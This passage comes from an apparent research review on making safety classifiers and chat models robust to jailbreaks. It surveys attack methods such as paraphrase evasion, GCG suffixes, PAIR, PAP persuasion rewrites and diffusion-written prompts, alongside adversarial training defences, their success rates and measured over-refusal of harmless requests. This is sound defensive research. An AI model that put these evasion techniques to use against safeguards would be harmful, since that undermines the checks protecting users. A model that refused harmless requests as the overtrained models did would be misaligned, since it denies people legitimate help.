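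Suspicion rates were very similar in the two studies. In Morris and colleagues' test, people identified 57% of altered sentences as computer-altered and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. Participants in both studies knew that some texts were altered, and ordinary readers are probably less alert. The nine attacks date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly replace single words, so these results are weak evidence of how people would react to a sentence rewritten by a recent language model.

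The findings on grammar are harder to interpret. Participants who saw both versions said that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. This gap supports Dyrmishi and colleagues' warning against replacing people with a grammar checker. They also report, with surprise, that texts with grammar errors aroused less suspicion, but they may have read the answers backwards. The questionnaire asked whether a text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the columns in the paper's table show the answers to this question, people suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct, as one would expect.

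### Model judges

Human ratings are too slow for a training loop that produces thousands of edits, so developers often ask a language model to judge instead. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) did this to test six openly available safety classifiers that check a chatbot's answers. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased the answers and then discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Among answers that a classifier had confidently labelled unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Among answers it had confidently labelled safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it labelled unsafe.

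These rates depend on the judge. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, over 90% of those the judge accepted as highly similar really were. Even a low error rate matters when one bad paraphrase is enough to spoil a result. Suppose that 5% of accepted paraphrases change the meaning and each answer has ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A search makes this worse because it selects edits that change the classifier's label, and edits that change the meaning are more likely to do so. The same problem affects an RL attacker whose reward depends on a judge's verdict.

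Using the same model to write and judge edits is also risky, because it may overlook its own mistakes. Even the paper's opening example of equivalent sentences is debatable. It pairs "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" with "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations," but only the second implies that the request was unsafe. One classifier gave them safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41, respectively.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, to judge whether chat models had complied with harmful requests. Each judge scored every answer from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the median score was used. The paper cites earlier evidence that model judges are influenced by the length and order of answers and favour their own output. It adds that a judge trained to be safe may give cautious scores and so miss successful attacks. The three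 judges were also the models under attack, so each sometimes graded its own answers.

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three judges each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 10% when they all err on the same sentences. Owiredu-Ashley's study had only 15 conversations, too few for a precise estimate of reliability. It also tested judgements of compliance, and a model may be better or worse at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

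### Guarantees for a listed set of edits

A developer can avoid judging each edit by listing the permitted edits in advance. Jia and colleagues gave every word a list of allowed replacements and trained classifiers that, for many texts, provably keep the correct label under every combination of replacements. This guarantee, called certified robustness, doesn't depend on how well an attacker searches, which matters because a typical film review in their data had about $10^{31}$ possible versions.

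The spam filter with four words shows how a certificate can cover so many versions. "Win a free prize today" scores 1.5, and anything above zero is spam. Suppose the only permitted edit replaces "prize" (weight 1) with "gift" (weight 0). The lowest possible score is then 0.5, so the filter is certified for this message. With more replacements, the lowest score is found by adding up the lowest weight at each position. For 20 words with five substitutes each, this requires checking 120 weights instead of trillions of messages.

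But "Win a prize today at no cost" scores −0.5 and still gets through. That rewrite removes one word and adds three, so it isn't on the list and the certificate doesn't cover it.

A neural network needs a more elaborate calculation, interval bound propagation. For each position in the text, it finds the lowest and highest value that any permitted word has in each dimension of its embedding. It then works out, layer by layer, how low and how high each later value could be. The resulting range includes every permitted text but may be too wide, so the method can fail to certify a text that is in fact safe. Jia and colleagues trained their models to make the worst end of the range less harmful. These are the results for one type of network on film reviews:

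| Training | Accuracy against a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random permitted replacements | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The attack may miss a successful edit and the certificate may be too cautious, so true robust accuracy on the test reviews lies between the values in the two columns. For the certified model, these values differ by less than one percentage point. The p-robustness theorem for malware detectors gives no such lower limit unless the attacker is known to be optimal. However, obtaining the certificate reduced accuracy on unmodified reviews from 89% to 81%.

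How well the certificate matches human judgement depends on the list of allowed replacements. The FGA attack in the human study, which comes from Jia and colleagues' work, uses a similar list. Of the nine attacks, it raised the least suspicion and had the best meaning score, but that score was only 2.67 out of 4, which still leaves many doubtful replacements. A certificate covers those too, so it requires the classifier to keep its label even where the meaning has changed.

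Later work varied the list and the method. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) also covered character changes, and found weaknesses in adversarially trained models when it checked every permitted edit. *SAFER* (2020) defined the problem using a fixed table of synonyms and a limit on the number of words replaced.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify large language models without access to their internals. Their method hides random words, fills the gaps with similar ones and takes a majority vote over many such versions. If $s$ of $n$ words stay visible and an attacker changes $d$ of them, the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

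$$\Delta = 1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}$$

With 4 of 20 words visible, the chance $\Delta$ that at least one changed word is visible is 20% for one changed word, 37% for two and 51% for three. In the most cautious version of the guarantee, a two-label classifier needs a majority of more than $50\%+\Delta$. That is 70% for one changed word and 87% for two, but impossible for three because it exceeds 100%. The calculation is simplest if the hidden words stay blank. When the method replaces them with synonyms, a changed word can still influence its replacement, so the guarantee needs further assumptions. It also applies to a text that a language model has shortened by removing the less important words.

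Limiting only the number of changed words also allows edits that change the meaning. A classifier certified against any one-word change must give "The museum is open" and "The museum is closed" the same label. For a safety classifier, this would often be a mistake, because one word can separate a harmful request from a harmless one.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, train small networks so that their output changes little and smoothly when words change. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on questions from Yahoo, but their results table lists this figure as accuracy under one attack, which is weaker evidence than a certificate. By their definition, the figure covers only the 63.3% of questions that the model labelled correctly before the attack, so the model labelled about 57% of all questions correctly under attack. Like Jia and colleagues, they cover only replacements and leave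 deletions to future work. They note that many certified defences assume the developer knows the attacker's list of synonyms, which is often unrealistic.

Safety classifiers have to handle much freer rewriting. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes defining a set of texts around a prompt, one both meaningful and small enough to check, as an open problem. The researchers instead check the last list of numbers that the classifier computes before its decision. They trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text and drew boxes around the numbers for 10,000 harmful texts. They then tested whether every point in a box would count as harmful, and all three classifiers failed.

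The worst point in a box combines the least harmful value of every feature, and perhaps no text has all those values at once. Kezins and colleagues can't turn these points back into text, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem again, so it is unknown whether anyone could write a message that exploits them.

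## How does training on gradient attacks compare with training on fluent rewrites?

Most direct comparisons of these two kinds of training used chat models rather than safety classifiers. On one of them, Zephyr-7B, training on gradient-built suffixes and training on fluent rewrites left nearly opposite weaknesses. An attacker who could use several kinds of attack succeeded equally often against both versions. Training on fluent rewrites after a gradient attack had shifted their embeddings worked much better than either method.

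### Three kinds of gradient-based training

The three main methods have nearly the same objective and differ in their perturbation sets. Each training example has a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y$, such as "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack searches the perturbation set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ for the altered prompt that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

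Training then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of

$$\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x}) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first two terms discourage the harmful answer and encourage the safe one. The third uses ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$ to help keep the model from refusing everything.

| Method | What the attack may change | Do the results match a text? |
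|---|---|---|
| Suffix training (R2D2) | A fixed number of tokens after the prompt | Yes, though usually one that a perplexity filter would flag |
| Embedding training (CAT) | The embedding of each token, by a small distance | Almost never |
| Activation training (LAT) | Numbers inside the network, by a limited distance | Almost never |

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the adversarial training method R2D2 and a benchmark of harmful requests. Because building a single suffix with GCG took 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves a few of them at each training step. It replaces a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the suffixes varied.

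*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) keeps the objective and changes the perturbation set. The attack moves each token's embedding $E(v_i)$ to $E(v_i)+\delta_i$, where the norm of $\delta_i$ is at most $\epsilon$. For the 7-billion-parameter models, $\epsilon$ was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding norm. Projected gradient descent finds a harmful shift in ten steps because it doesn't have to choose between tokens.

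*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies the same idea deeper in the network. It treats the model as a function $f_\theta$ that turns text $x$ into internal activations, followed by a function $g_\theta$ that turns those activations into an answer. The attack adds a shift $\delta$ to the activations, so the model computes $g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta)$.

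### Why shifted embeddings rarely match text

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "parcel" at $(1.0,\ 0.2)$ and its nearest neighbour "package" at $(0.9,\ 0.5)$. The distance between them is about 0.32. An attack that can move an embedding by up to 0.1 can reach every point in a small disc around "parcel", but the disc contains no other word. A radius of 0.4 would include "package", but the attack would have to land exactly on that one point among infinitely many. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and the attack shifts the embedding of every token in the prompt at once.

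The perturbation set also leaves out most feasible edits, such as any rewrite that adds words or changes their order. The malware research gave a theoretical justification for training on infeasible examples when the perturbation set contained every feasible change. That justification doesn't apply here, so any protection against real text has to come from the model generalising beyond the attacks it was trained on.

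Training on embedding attacks gives some protection against attacks made of real tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of suffix attacks on Mistral-7B from 87.5% to 17.5%. Fine-tuning Gemma without any attack barely changed its resistance to suffixes, so the embedding shifts were essential. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation of why these shifts help against real-token jailbreaks, based on a theory of how models learn from examples in their prompts.

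Protection against fluent attacks was less reliable. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's answers. PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B and stayed at 40% on the small model Phi-3-mini. But PAIR never succeeded against a second version of Phi-3-mini, also trained on embedding shifts, with a different loss and other settings. How well robustness transfers to other attacks therefore depends on more than the perturbation set.

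Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks, and suggest that the first could serve as a proxy for the second. The p-value of 0.0075 is what one would expect from a sample of only four models, and the correlation does not cover rewrites.

### Training on fluent attacks

Before any of these methods existed, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) described a text classifier trained on fluent attacks to recognise passages in which someone gets injured. Contractors rewrote such passages until the classifier missed the injury, and the researchers trained later classifiers on a broader pool of attacks.

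The contractors' tool accepted only passages that got past the classifier under attack, so each classifier missed every attack aimed at it. The classifiers can be usefully compared only on attacks aimed at the others, and later classifiers missed fewer of these. The attacks that succeeded against later classifiers also tended to describe milder or less certain injuries. This second finding comes from one researcher, who rated ten passages per classifier without knowing which classifier each passage had got past. The experiment is direct evidence that training on fluent attacks can make a safety classifier more robust, but it doesn't show whether training on gradient attacks would have worked as well.

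*MIXAT* makes this comparison for chat models. Its rewrites come from PAP, in which a language model rephrases a harmful request using one of 40 fixed persuasion strategies. During training, *MIXAT* picks a strategy at random for each rewrite. The rewriting model never learns from the target's answers, so it differs from an RL attacker in both search method and training loop.

PAP's rewrites are fluent, but nothing guarantees that they keep the original meaning. In one example, a request for propaganda denying a regime's crimes becomes a request for an objective article about how people describe that regime. Answering the second request could be much less harmful than answering the first. The fluent rewrites in this experiment therefore may not meet a careful definition of feasibility, which requires edits to preserve meaning.

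### Opposite weaknesses on Zephyr-7B

The next table gives the attack success rates on Zephyr-7B. PAIR and TAP use a language model to refine prompts, and the human-written jailbreaks are templates shared online. In the "any attack" column, a request counts as broken if at least one of seven tests succeeded. Those tests also include AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks, and the plain request. The last column shows the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

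| Trained on | Suffixes | PAP rewrites | PAIR | TAP | Human-written | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 15% | 45% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding shifts (CAT) | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewrites | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
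| Rewrites and embedding shifts | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| Rewrites, shifts and suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on suffix attacks stopped every suffix attack but left the model vulnerable to most persuasive rewrites. Training on rewrites had the opposite result. Similarly, the malware detectors resisted only the attack they had been trained on.

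Fluency alone is hard to square with the results on human-written jailbreaks. These jailbreaks are written in ordinary language, yet they succeeded 57.5% of the time against the rewrite-trained model and only 5% of the time against the embedding-trained model. Training on embeddings that match no text therefore protected better against these fluent prompts than training on fluent rewrites did. A possible reason is that the rewrites all try to persuade, while the jailbreak templates may work in other ways.

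Activation training was hard to tune on this model. In one version, at least one attack worked on 97.5% of harmful requests, though the model answered 93.2% of harmless ones. In another, attacks worked on 52.5% of harmful requests, but the model answered only 38.4% of harmless ones. The method's developers had released a Llama3-8B model that did better, with 40% and 63.6%, but retraining with their public code gave 67.5% and 84.4%.

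### Did suffix training also stop fluent attacks?

In the table's second row, suffix training seems to have protected Zephyr-7B against PAIR and TAP, two attacks that write fluent prompts. One possible reason is over-refusal, since the model answered only a third of the harmless requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the model's refusals depended on grammar. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Most harmful requests in its training data were commands, and it had apparently learned to refuse commands. When they wrote 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, the model answered 42.5% of them. When they phrased harmful requests politely, it complied with 12.5%.

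Other measurements of the same model also cast doubt on the low success rates of 7.5% and 15%. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on 200 requests, and PAIR succeeded on 57.5% and TAP on 76.5%, compared with 70% and 83% for the ordinary Zephyr-7B. They observed that the benefit was smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training. Xhonneux and colleagues list 60% for PAIR in their table and 40% in their text. Even *MIXAT* reports 87.5% for PAIR and 62.5% for TAP on a second set of 40 harmful prompts. The low rates look like exceptions and are weak evidence that suffix training protects against fluent attacks.

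Rewrite training did better than suffix training on the second set of prompts, where the tests left out suffix attacks and human-written jailbreaks. At least one of the remaining attacks worked on 95% of the prompts against the suffix-trained model, but on only 15% against the rewrite-trained one. So the equal totals of 77.5% depend on which attacks the researchers counted. A developer who expects mainly persuasive rewrites would have good reason to prefer rewrite training.

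### What embedding shifts add to rewrites

The combined method, called MixAT, places a small region of shifted embeddings around each rewrite. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewrites of a prompt, its perturbation set is

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

By default, half of the attacked prompts in training are rewrites and half are originals, and all have shifted embeddings. Three further runs separate the effects of rewriting and of shifting embeddings more cleanly, because each uses only one kind of prompt. All three use the same short training schedule.

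| Prompts | Embedding shifts | Suffixes | PAP rewrites | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | yes | 12.5% | 47.5% | 75% | 45.6% |
| Rewrites | no | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewrites | yes | 2.5% | 0% | 12.5% | 93.6% |

The last two rows differ only in the embedding shifts. Adding them cut the share of requests broken by any attack from 77.5% to 12.5%, with almost no change in over-refusal. The first and last rows differ only in the prompts, and using rewrites brought a similar improvement. The shifts and the rewrites therefore each contributed something the other did not. A gradient attack can be useful even when its results match no text, if it starts from the right text.

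*MIXAT* attributes the benefit to wider coverage. A comparison of a few example prompts suggested that shifting a rewrite moves it further from the original request than rewriting or shifting alone. Another explanation is that the shifts make a limited set of rewrites harder to memorise, since the model never sees exactly the same point twice. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

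The evidence that the shifts have to start from the rewrites is less clear. The DualAT variant trains on unshifted rewrites and shifted originals in separate batches. With DualAT, 22.5% of requests to Zephyr-7B and 37.5% of requests to Llama3-8B succeeded under at least one attack, compared with 15% and 25% with MixAT. But when rewrites made up 70% of the attacked prompts, the rate on Zephyr-7B was lower with DualAT (15%) than with MixAT (20%).

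### Other models and the size of the test

Rewrite training did much worse on a larger model. On Qwen2.5-32B, PAP's success rate fell only from 60% to 35%, and at least one attack still worked on every request. The success rate of suffix attacks rose from 70% to 80%, and AutoDAN's rose from 17.5% to 55%. But combined training on the same model, with rewrites from the same strategies, reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack worked to 7.5%. The rewrites evidently contained useful information that the model did not learn when trained on them alone.

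Combined training also had a weak result on Mistral-7B, where at least one attack worked on 52.5% of requests and suffixes alone worked on 40%. That is still better than 100% for rewrite training and 95% for embedding training.

All these rates come from 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The 15% rate for combined training on Zephyr-7B represents six requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 30%. After adding suffixes, the rate is 7.5%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 20%. The benefit of adding suffixes is therefore uncertain from the Zephyr-7B results alone, but the rate also fell from 25% to 15% on Llama3-8B and from 15% to 5% on Qwen2.5-14B. The drop from 77.5% to 15% is a difference of 25 requests, which is too large to attribute to chance.

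Repeating the attacks also changes the results. Three runs of PAIR against the same embedding-trained model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests. Results for combined training varied much less, with total attack success of 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% in three runs. This variation may explain why *MIXAT* gives 15% in its main table and 12.5% in its text. Over-refusal was less stable. Three training runs with different random seeds produced models that answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest's harmless requests.

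A larger test with 240 requests supports the main comparison. It left out suffix attacks, which would have taken six days per model, and human-written jailbreaks. For 56.2% of requests, at least one of the remaining attacks worked after embedding training, compared with 6.7% after combined training.

### Costs

Suffix training takes by far the most computation of these methods. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes through the model as the version of their own training with the different loss, and their figures for CAT imply a ratio of about 700. But they based the R2D2 count on 2,000 training steps with 32 attacked prompts each, following its public code, while Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with 8 prompts each. With the smaller numbers, the attacks in R2D2 would take one sixteenth as much computation.

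*MIXAT* estimates that training Zephyr-7B costs $192 with suffixes, $20 with embedding attacks, $9 with rewrites, and $11 with rewrites and embedding shifts combined. Adding suffixes to a tenth of the prompts raised the cost of the combined method to about $80. The rewrites themselves cost less than a dollar.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found the opposite order, with feasible attacks always slower to generate than infeasible ones. PAP is faster than the feasible attacks they tested because it writes its prompts without querying the target, while TextFooler and AIMED search for a change that fools the particular model. An attacker that tests many rewrites against the target would lose some of this speed advantage.

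Suffix training may also become cheaper. According to *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), a model can learn to resist long suffixes by training on much shorter ones. If $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of tokens in the training and test suffixes, the theoretical limit on the model's error grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

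With training suffixes of 10 tokens and test suffixes of 100, the ratio is 1. If the attacker moves to 400 tokens, the developer can bring the ratio back to 1 by training on suffixes of only 20 tokens. The proof covers only linear transformers, which are simplified models, but in experiments with real chat models the attack success rate also rose with this ratio. Because the result is about robustness carrying over from short suffixes to long ones, within one perturbation set, it gives no reason to expect protection against rewrites.

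Generating the attacks only once also saves time, but with combined training it left Llama3-8B much less robust to several kinds of attack. PAIR's success rate rose from 2.5% to 30%, that of human-written jailbreaks from 0% to 25%, and that of suffix attacks from 22.5% to 40%. PAP's rewrites don't depend on the model being trained, whether they are generated once or repeatedly, so the loss probably came from embedding shifts that no longer suited the model as it changed.

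### Prompts missing from the training data

Combined training looks much weaker in a newer test. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training can fail in two ways. The search may miss the most damaging small change to a training prompt, or the training data may lack whole kinds of prompts. Most research has addressed the first problem, but Hu and colleagues say the second explains why models that resist elaborate attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense.

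Attacks can be divided into data-specific and model-specific prompts. A data-specific prompt is likely to be followed by a harmful answer in natural language generally, so it tends to work on many models. A model-specific prompt exploits a peculiarity of one model, as most GCG suffixes do, and seldom works on others.

Hu and colleagues found data-specific prompts using a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. When given a harmful answer, the model proposes prompts that could have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to train. They did not require the prompts to keep the meaning of an original request, because for a chat model the harm is in the answer. Training a classifier that checks only prompts would need more care, since a prompt can draw out a harmful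 answer without being harmful itself.

Their method, DAT, then shifts the embeddings of these prompts during training. They tested it on Llama3-8B with 100 harmful requests:

| Trained on | Suffixes | Random alterations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding shifts (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
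| Rewrites, shifts and suffixes (MixAT) | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Diffusion-written prompts and shifts (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The pattern matches the one on Zephyr-7B. Training on either natural prompts or embedding shifts alone left 88% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack, while training on both left 36%. The benefit of combining the two is considerably more credible because a different research group found it, using a different source of prompts and a larger set of requests.

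The comparison between DAT and MixAT is less fair. DAT trained on prompts from the same method that produced the most damaging test attack, so that attack was not held out for DAT. The full test also included PAIR and repeated plain requests. Without the diffusion-written prompts, the four remaining success rates against MixAT add up to 10%, so those attacks succeeded on at most 10 of the 100 requests. For DAT, the number is between 8 and 18. DAT's large advantage therefore depends on the type of attack included in its training.

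Even so, 77% is a poor result for MixAT, since the MixAT paper reported 15% for the same kind of training on Llama3-8B. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT relied too much on model-specific attacks such as GCG. This explanation is doubtful because only a tenth of its attacked prompts had suffixes, while 45% were persuasive rewrites that PAP generated without using the model being trained. A simpler possibility is that PAP's 40 persuasion strategies cover only a small part of what people can write.

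Raising the number of diffusion-written prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22% and hardly changed over-refusal. The prompts' effectiveness also mattered. After adjustment for over-refusal, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts withstood 78% of diffusion attacks, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, still better than training on 16 ineffective ones. Similarly, training raw-binary malware detectors on random feasible changes had helped much less than training them on changes selected to fool the detector.

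A theorem describes when generated prompts can stand in for real ones. Suppose that the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and that the probabilities the generator assigns to any set of prompts differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The worst-case loss on generated prompts, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$, then stays close to the true value $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$:

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

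With $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two can differ by at most 0.2. Estimating $\varepsilon$ is difficult because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts, and attackers can change it by writing differently.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, left the attacks alone and changed how training combines their losses. An ordinary average can hide a few attacks that work very well. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average over $n$ examples with

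$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\tau$ controls how strongly the hardest examples dominate. The full objective also contains a term that limits how far the weights can move from equal ones. Take four attacks with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their average is 2, and each counts for a quarter. With $\tau = 10$, the formula gives 2.16 and the hardest attack counts for 33%. With $\tau = 1$, it gives 3.67 and that attack counts for 95%. In the most successful version, the method recalculates $\tau$ at every training step.

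On Mistral-7B, adding this to the variant of embedding training with the different loss reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. Combined training had less room to improve. Its average on Llama3-8B fell from 3.1% to 1.3%, mainly because the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 12.5% to 5%. Some models became more robust but also refused more harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%.

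The tests again used 40 harmful requests, and the attacks were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and suffixes. They did not include PAP, PAIR or TAP, so they don't show whether reweighting helps against newly written fluent prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks very different from those in training. Reweighting can't emphasise a kind of prompt that is missing from the training data.

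## What has training against reinforcement-learned text attackers achieved?

An RL attacker may find kinds of prompts that a fixed set of rewrites misses. Since 2025, several groups have trained chat models against such attackers. These models resist more held-out attacks than before, and most refuse only slightly more harmless requests. There is much less evidence on safety classifiers, and no published study appears to have trained the same classifier once against an RL attacker and once against a gradient attack.

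### Rewards that discourage invalid rewrites

AutoRobust's malware agent could not produce an invalid change because forbidden actions had no effect. A language model that rewrites prompts can write anything, so researchers use the reward to discourage rewrites that are garbled or no longer harmful. This is a soft limit, since the attacker will still break it when doing so increases its total reward.

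The simplest design adds a similarity score to the reward:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{sem}}$$

Here $r_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the target's confidence in the correct label falls, and $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the similarity between the two texts according to a sentence encoder. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried eleven values of $\alpha$ and found that none made the attack consistently stronger. They chose $\alpha = 1$, which gives similarity no weight, and their attacker produced misspellings. The altered prompts had similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99, so giving similarity some weight might not have prevented the misspellings.

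Another common limit is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the attacker's writing drifts away from that of an ordinary language model. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, derive what the best attacker does under such a penalty. It writes a text $\tilde{x}$ with probability

$$p(\tilde{x}) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x})\, e^{r(\tilde{x})/\beta}$$

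where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the ordinary model's probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Their reward $r$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose this probability is 90% for an ordinary rewrite and 1% for a garbled one that the ordinary model writes 1,000 times less often. The reward favours the garbled text by a factor of $90^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the factor is 90, and the attacker still writes the garbled text 11 times less often. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 8,100, and it writes the garbled text eight times more often.

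A third design asks a judge whether the rewrite has kept the harmful intent. It then matters how the reward combines the judge's score with the attack's success. Take three hypothetical rewrites, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Rewrite | Gets past the target | Keeps the intent | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Original request, barely changed | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
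| Partly successful disguise | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Averaging the two scores ranks the disguise last, although it is the only rewrite that gets anything harmful past the target. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies them. Its judge compares the target's answer with the original request. A safety classifier that reads only prompts produces no answer to compare, so its developer would have to judge the rewritten prompt instead.

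*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser check. Its attacker earns a bonus if a classifier gives the rewrite the same label, harmful or harmless, as the original, so a request for one harmful thing may become a request for another. This is acceptable for training a classifier, as long as the label stays correct.

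Without such a check, the defender can learn to refuse harmless requests. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward for refusing on the label of the original request. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the defender answers it, the formula as written gives the defender one reward for a safe answer and subtracts another for not refusing. If both rewards are 1, the defender scores 0 for a sensible answer and 2 for an unnecessary refusal. The attacker's score is the opposite, so it does better when its request becomes harmless and is answered than when it fails with a harmful request.

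### Early work on text classifiers

In *LexicalAT* (2019), Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers against a generator that used reinforcement learning to learn which words to replace. The trained classifiers made fewer errors on test data. The generator took its replacements from WordNet, a database of related words. This limit resembles AutoRobust's list of permitted changes, but WordNet also links words that are not synonyms, such as "fox" and "wolf", so a permitted replacement could still change the meaning.

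In *RADAR* (2023), Hu, Chen and Ho trained a detector of AI-written text against a paraphraser that was rewarded when the detector classified its output as human-written. The detector was then trained on the paraphrases. It performed better than earlier detectors on text from a paraphraser it had not been trained against. Labels are more reliable in this task than for harmful prompts, because a machine's paraphrase is still machine-written even if its meaning changes.

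### One model as attacker and defender

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, has a single chat model alternate between attack and defence. As attacker, it rewrites one of 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. As defender, it answers the rewrite without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The attacker wins if it obtains a harmful answer or gets the defender to refuse a harmless request. Including harmless requests prevents the defender from winning by refusing everything.

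The researchers also trained the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions received extra training on ordinary conversation. The first two columns of results come from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful and harmless prompts.

| Training | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
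|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play made the model more robust than training on fixed attacks did and barely increased over-refusal. Without the conversation training, generating new attacks lengthened training by 44% to 48%. Self-play also helped against held-out attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, in which agents plan an attack over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Liu and colleagues did not include gradient attacks on tokens in these tests, but other researchers later tested their method against one such attack, GCG.

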